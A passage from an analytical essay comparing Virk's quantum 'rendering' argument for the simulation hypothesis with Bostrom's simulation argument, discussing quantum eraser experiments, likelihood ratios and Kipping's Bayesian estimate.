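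Gauthier and colleagues wanted to know whether the quantum prediction still held when nothing ever measured the marker, since something eventually had in earlier experiments. They were not testing the simulation hypothesis. They also set the mirror seconds before each measurement, too early for a direct test of faster-than-light messages. But the result bears directly on the idea that fringes return when path data is unavailable. It may be stronger evidence against that idea than the 16 per cent limit suggests. The limit is based only on idlers that demonstrably reached the roof, but path data is just as unavailable when an idler is lost in the fibre as when it is lost in space. If fringes returned whenever path data was unavailable, most of the unsorted data should have shown them.

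There is less public evidence from tests of Campbell's own proposals. A speaker biography, the University of Arizona's *TSC 2026 Speaker*, still carries an old announcement that experiments were under way at a Californian university, with first results due in late 2023 or early 2024. Psi Encyclopedia's *Thomas Warren Campbell* reports that seven quantum eraser experiments over three years at Polytechnique Montréal falsified one version of his hypothesis. Its source is a 2026 personal communication from David Chartrand, executive director of the non-profit that Campbell founded to support such work. The report is more believable because the non-profit has little reason to invent a result against its founder. But no published paper appears to describe the methods or data, so the result is provisional, as the encyclopedia says.

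### Whether consciousness causes collapse

In *Quantum mechanics needs no consciousness (and the other way around)*, Yu and Nikolić (2010) argued that earlier experiments had already refuted the view that consciousness causes collapse. If collapse requires a conscious observer, they reasoned, fringes should remain visible until the path information enters someone's mind. On that view, fringes should appear when nobody tries to measure the path, when only something like a single atom stores the path information, and when the information reaches a person's eyes but the person is too distracted to notice it. Experiments had found no fringes in the first two situations. Nobody had tried the third, but Yu and Nikolić expected no fringes there either.

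Knight (2020) replied in *Quantum Mechanics May Need Consciousness* that they had confused the absence of collapse with the presence of fringes. The interference formula supports this reply, because its derivation uses a superposition of both paths that never collapses, yet the fringes vanish when g is 0. Entanglement alone removes the fringes, so their absence cannot show that a collapse has happened, with or without a conscious observer. Knight adds that if fringes did reveal whether a collapse would ever occur, someone could arrange to erase the path information only if the Red Sox won a future World Series, then learn from the screen today whether they would win.

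Knight is right about the logic, but the reply only rebuts an argument against the consciousness view and provides no evidence for it. A test of that view would have to put a conscious observer into a superposition and then reverse the whole process to see whether the superposition had survived. De Barros and Oas think this is impossible in practice, because a living observer is warm and the experimenter would have to control the quantum state of all the surrounding heat. The C70 experiment illustrates the difficulty, since one or two photons were enough to halve the visibility for a single molecule.

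Some versions of the view that consciousness causes collapse make testable predictions. In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021), Chalmers and McQueen combined a mathematical theory of consciousness with equations for collapse. They found that the quantum Zeno effect, in which constant observation stops a system from changing, rules out the simple versions. More complex versions fit the evidence so far, and experiments with quantum computers could in principle test them. But a 2025 review, *The Quantum Measurement Problem*, calls the hypothesis "discredited" and says Wigner gave it up after learning of early work on decoherence.

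### Rendering that matches quantum mechanics exactly

The same difficulty applies to some versions of the rendering idea. Suppose a server stores the joint state of a particle, its marker and the detectors, and chooses outcomes only when a player reads the data. If it chooses them with the probabilities that quantum mechanics gives, the player will find no fringes in the unsorted eraser data and two shifted sets of fringes after sorting. Launching the idlers will not change these results. No interference experiment could distinguish this server from a world without one.

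Experiments can therefore exclude a rendering rule only if it makes different predictions from quantum mechanics, as the rule proposed by Campbell and colleagues does. Virk's looser rule, to render only what is needed, can avoid such a conflict if what is "needed" always matches the quantum predictions. But he then cannot use the disappearance of the fringes as a sign that the world responds to players, because a photon that nobody will ever see also removes the fringes.

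## How the argument differs from Bostrom's, and how much quantum mechanics can count as evidence

Virk's argument depends on quantum mechanics being more likely in a simulated world than in an unsimulated one. This might be true even if no interference experiment can reveal rendering. Nick Bostrom's simulation argument does not depend on this claim, because it makes no use of quantum measurement.

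### Bostrom's three propositions

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, starts from two assumptions. One is that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. The other is that a technologically mature civilisation, which he calls posthuman, would have computing power to spare. He estimates that simulating the mental lives of everyone who has ever lived would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, so it could get through all of human history in a millionth of a second or less. Bostrom calls such a run an ancestor simulation. He argues that at least one of these propositions is true:

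1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The argument works by counting people. Let f be the share of civilisations that reach the capacity to run ancestor simulations and do run them, and let N be the average number that each of these runs. If a simulation contains as many people as a real history, there are fN simulated people for every unsimulated one, and the simulated fraction is

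fN / (fN + 1)

Suppose only one civilisation in a thousand runs simulations, but each of those runs a million. Then f is 0.001, N is 1,000,000 and fN is 1,000, so the simulated fraction is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. With the same N, the fraction falls below 1 per cent only if fewer than about one civilisation in 100 million runs simulations. This is why Bostrom says that either f is close to zero, because civilisations go extinct or lack interest in running simulations, or nearly everyone like us is simulated.

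Bostrom gets from that fraction to a belief about ourselves by using what he calls a bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of all people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and we have no information about which group we belong to, we should assign probability x to living in one. He compares this to a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If 30 per cent of people carry it and you have never been tested, you should think there is a 30 per cent chance that you do.

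Bostrom's argument leaves open which of its propositions is true, so it does not by itself show that we live in a simulation. In 2003 he thought it sensible to divide one's belief roughly evenly among them. In his 2025 FAQ, he gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but prefers not to name a figure.

Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, distinguishes four readings of the indifference principle and argues that none supports Bostrom's conclusion. A related objection is that our evidence includes objects as well as experiences. Someone who sees a wooden desk has the desk as evidence, while a simulated person has only a simulated desk, so their evidence differs. The philosopher David Chalmers replies that we cannot assume we have the wooden desk rather than the simulated one, since that is part of what we are trying to find out.

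Aaronson has a different worry, that the argument undermines its own premises. Our descendants' computers would have to fit inside our universe, so any universe they simulated would presumably be smaller than ours. By the same reasoning, anyone simulating us would live in a bigger universe than ours and would not be our descendants. Bostrom's FAQ answers a similar objection by considering two cases. If we are not in a simulation, we can trust our evidence about computing, and the argument works. If we are in one, he says, the third proposition is true anyway. That second conclusion does not follow, because one simulated world would not show that almost everyone like us lives in a simulation.

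### Rendering as a saving and rendering as a trace

The two arguments overlap less than their shared talk of simulations suggests.

| | Bostrom's simulation argument | Virk's rendering argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Premises** | Computers can be conscious; mature civilisations could afford huge numbers of simulations; the indifference principle holds | Simulators have limited resources and render on demand; quantum properties become definite only on observation; rendering explains this best |
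| **Kind of evidence** | Estimates of future computing power, and counting | Quantum experiments, and a comparison with games |
| **Conclusion** | At least one of three propositions is true | Quantum measurement is evidence that we live in a simulation |
| **Where the minds are** | Inside the simulation | Inside it, or outside it as players |
| **What would count against it** | Good reason to think that computers cannot be conscious or that simulations cost too much | Good reason to think that unobserved particles have definite properties, or that simulators would be no more likely to choose quantum physics |

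Bostrom relies on rendering on demand too. He estimates the computing power needed to simulate brains and leaves out nearly all the physics around them. He thinks a simulation could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form and fill in what an electron microscope shows only when somebody uses one. He makes an exception for computers, which might have to be simulated down to their individual logic elements because people can check whether a computer gives the right answers.

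For Bostrom, this shows only that simulations are computationally feasible, and the technique works best if nobody inside notices it. Virk treats it as something we can detect. But players don't normally notice rendering in a game, because when a character turns round, the trees behind look as if they had been there all along. Houman Owhadi, a mathematician who worked on the tests that Campbell proposed, says in Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* that a simulation with infinite computing power would be impossible to detect. A search therefore has to assume that the power is limited. Virk also has to assume that the simulators can run a world full of people but cannot, or do not bother to, hide how they do it.

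The arguments also differ over who we might be. In *Reality+*, Chalmers (2022) calls people with biological bodies outside the simulation "biosims", and people who exist wholly inside it "pure sims". Virk's role-playing version makes us something like biosims. Bostrom's counting favours pure sims because they are probably easier to make in large numbers, as Chalmers (2024) points out in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*. Virk accepts that Bostrom's logic favours the non-player version of the hypothesis. He could try to extend the counting to players by supposing that each lives many lives, but this would add an assumption about people outside the simulation.

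Pure sims are possible only if computers can be conscious. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) argues that the main reasons for thinking a mind could run on any suitable hardware are not good. If he is right, this weakens Bostrom's argument more than Virk's, because Virk's can instead rely on players with biological brains.

### Glitches and physical tests

Virk told Keating on Into the Impossible that some strange experiences could be glitches. He suggested that déjà vu might occur when a simulation runs again with a variable changed, and that ghosts might be old data replaying because the program has not yet cleared it from memory. Bostrom is very sceptical of such claims in his FAQ. He argues that we should expect these reports even if we do not live in a simulation, since people hallucinate, misremember and commit fraud. Even if we do live in one, he thinks these are still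 the most likely explanations.

Bostrom also doubts that physics experiments would help. One proposal is to check whether the highest-energy cosmic rays travel more often in certain directions, as they might if the simulators computed space on a grid. Bostrom replies that physicists already have better grid methods that remove this effect from their simulations, and that simulators could fake the results anyway. According to Scientific American, even a positive result would not prove a simulation, because base reality might have the same property.

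Bostrom thinks that even if a decisive test existed, we should probably not run it. He cites the philosopher Preston Greene, who argues that simulators studying how unsimulated civilisations develop might shut down a simulation whose inhabitants had discovered they were simulated. Bostrom says that reasoning about the simulation argument doesn't carry this risk, because people in unsimulated civilisations would reason about it too.

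Bostrom accepts that some observations would be evidence that we live in a simulation. For example, a window could appear in mid-air with a message telling us so, or the simulators could bring us into their world. If humanity approached technological maturity without meeting any great danger, that would be indirect evidence, because it would make the first proposition less likely and the other two more likely.

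### What the likelihood ratio has to be

Bostrom's point about glitches is an example of a general rule. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent probability that we live in a simulation, which is odds of 1 to 9.

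- **A ratio of 1** leaves the odds at 1 to 9, so the probability stays at 10 per cent.
- **A ratio of 3** changes the odds to 3 to 9, which is 25 per cent.
- **A ratio of one third** changes the odds to 1 to 27, which is about 3.6 per cent.

The two arguments could also work together. Bostrom's indifference principle applies only while we have no information about whether we are simulated, and Virk claims that quantum mechanics provides some. Bostrom's reasoning could supply the starting probability, which the evidence from quantum mechanics would then raise or lower.

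To justify a ratio above 1, Virk needs a reason to expect quantum mechanics more in simulated worlds than in unsimulated ones. Owhadi offers one. He says a pure simulation has no collapse to explain, because "everything is decided when you look at it". But not every simulation would work this way, and the ratio has to cover them all.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose an unsimulated world has a 20 per cent chance of being quantum, and one simulation in ten renders in a way that always looks quantum to the people inside, while the other nine have the same 20 per cent chance as an unsimulated world. The chance of quantum mechanics in a simulation is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28 per cent. That is 1.4 times the chance in an unsimulated world, so observing quantum mechanics would raise a 10 per cent probability that we live in a simulation to about 13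 per cent.

Now suppose the other nine simulators want to save computing power and so prefer classical physics, which takes much less computation to simulate on an ordinary computer. If their chance of choosing quantum physics is only 10 per cent, the total falls to 19 per cent and the ratio to 0.95, which makes quantum mechanics slight evidence against a simulation. Nobody knows the real values, so it is uncertain even whether quantum mechanics is evidence for or against a simulation.

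### A resemblance noticed afterwards

Physicists developed quantum mechanics in the 1920s, long before anyone compared it with a video game. People can easily find a programming explanation for a fact they already know. For example, Scientific American reports that the comedian Chuck Nice suggested to the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that nothing can travel faster than light because we might otherwise reach another galaxy before the programmers had finished it. If particles had turned out to have definite positions and follow exact rules, someone could have said that a program would behave that way too. A result doesn't support a hypothesis if the opposite result would also have been counted as support.

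The best reply is that old evidence can still support a new theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory allowed. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915, and physicists rightly counted this in favour of general relativity. Programmers also invented rendering on demand to make games run faster, so Virk did not make it up to fit quantum mechanics.

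This reply answers the complaint about timing, but the Mercury case has strengths that Virk's argument lacks. Einstein's equations gave the size of the extra shift, about 43 seconds of arc per century, without any adjustable parameters. Rendering on demand gives no such figure, and Virk was free to choose this resemblance from the many that a program might have to a physical world.

### Collapse and many-worlds

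Virk says that both collapse and many-worlds make more sense in a simulated world. They are rival accounts of what happens in a measurement, so a simulation could make both more likely only if it made some other account less likely. If there were no other account, evidence for one would be evidence against the other.

But the two interpretations are not the only possibilities, because a world could have been classical. This gives Virk a good reply. He can say that a simulation makes quantum physics of either kind more likely and classical physics less likely. His evidence would then be the behaviour common to both interpretations, such as the bands in the double-slit experiment, so he would not have to choose between them.

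Virk needs a different reason for each interpretation, because saving computation cannot explain a simulation that computes every result. For many-worlds, he told Keating that anyone who can run one simulation can run several, changing the variables to see which outcome is best. That is a sensible use of a simulation, but it gives us no reason to expect quantum mechanics. Separate runs of a program do not interfere with each other, so a simulator could run a classical world a thousand times with different variables and never produce the dark bands of an interference pattern.

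### Copied physics

Bostrom's argument is mainly about ancestor simulations, whose makers want to recreate their own past. A faithful simulation would copy the physics of its makers' world, or at least their scientists' results. The people inside would then find quantum mechanics only if it also held in base reality. Quantum mechanics would be equally likely to appear in the simulation and in base reality, so the likelihood ratio would be 1.

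Virk's best reply is that we might not be in an ancestor simulation. He told Keating that he disagrees with Bostrom on this, and that players often want experiences they cannot have at home, such as riding a dragon and shooting orcs. Bostrom himself wrote in his 2003 paper that the physics of the simulators' universe "may or may not resemble" ours. Chalmers adds a scientific motive, since simulating many universes with different laws would help researchers understand which kinds are possible.

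This reply keeps a ratio above 1 possible but gives little reason to expect one. Scientists who explore many sets of laws would simulate classical worlds as well as quantum ones, and a game designer could build a fantasy world without superposition. The reply also weakens the link with Bostrom's counting. Bostrom explains in his FAQ that he focused on ancestor simulations because the method is more solid there, and that it is less clear whether an indifference principle applies to observers who differ greatly.

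### Whether the question needs evidence

When people ask Aaronson whether he believes he lives in a simulation, he asks whether they mean one he could learn about by examining the world. If not, he has other things to worry about, and he thinks the discussion belongs with much older ones about God. If so, he wants to hear the evidence. A Windows error message across the sky would change his mind, but he does not expect to see one.

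Chalmers answered Aaronson on a conference panel in 2024, saying, by Aaronson's account, that having no empirical consequences makes a question bad for science but good for philosophy. He then asked Aaronson to imagine that we are running a simulation. We could truly say that the people in it live in a simulation, even if they could never find out. Chalmers concluded that the same claim about us must be either true or false. Aaronson replied that, without any consequences, he would call the question at most "pre-meaningful", his word for a question he neither accepts nor rejects until someone shows him what it means.

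Chalmers's example seems enough to show that the question has an answer. But it does not help the rendering argument, because Virk claims to have evidence, and for that claim he has to meet Aaronson's demand.

In *Reality+*, Chalmers argues that evidence could confirm a simulation but never rule one out. The simulators could reveal themselves and explain how the system works, whereas anything that seemed to prove our world unsimulated could itself be part of a simulation. Virk made a similar point when he told Keating that we cannot prove there are no asteroids anywhere in the universe but can find one. This is a fair defence against the charge that nothing could refute the hypothesis. But evidence could still count against a simulation without ruling it out. If finding quantum mechanics makes a simulation more likely, finding classical physics would have made it less likely.

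### Putting a number on it

Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, tries to calculate the probability without using quantum mechanics as evidence. Kipping, an astronomer, combines Bostrom's first two propositions into one hypothesis, that nobody ever runs simulations of conscious beings. He gives this a probability of one half, and gives the other half to the hypothesis that somebody does. If there are N simulated worlds and one base reality, and we are equally likely to be in any of them, the probability that we live in a simulation is

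½ × N / (N + 1)

With one simulated world, the probability that we live in a simulation is 25 per cent, and with 999 it is 49.95 per cent. It approaches 50 per cent as the number of simulated worlds grows but never reaches it. If humans created conscious simulations themselves, that would rule out the first hypothesis and make it very likely that we live in a simulation too.

The limit of 50 per cent comes entirely from the starting probabilities. Bostrom objected in Scientific American that each of his three propositions could just as well be given a probability of one third, which would lower the limit to about 33 per cent. Kipping thinks even one half may be too generous, because a hierarchy of worlds inside worlds is a more complicated hypothesis than a single physical world. Chalmers argues that a sceptic who gives a 10 per cent chance that conscious humanlike simulations are possible,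 and a separate 10 per cent chance that people would make many of them, should give a 1 per cent chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. He thinks even 1 per cent is enough to take the hypothesis seriously.

Virk's 2019 estimate of 50 to 100 per cent is higher, and in 2025 he told Keating he still thought a simulation was more likely than not. When Keating asked what had convinced him, Virk cited parallel advances in several fields and talked about realistic games, virtual reality headsets and chatbots that people treat as partners. These are reasons to think that a civilisation like ours could one day build a convincing simulated world, and their strength doesn't depend on evidence of quantum superposition. They therefore bear on whether Bostrom's first proposition is true.
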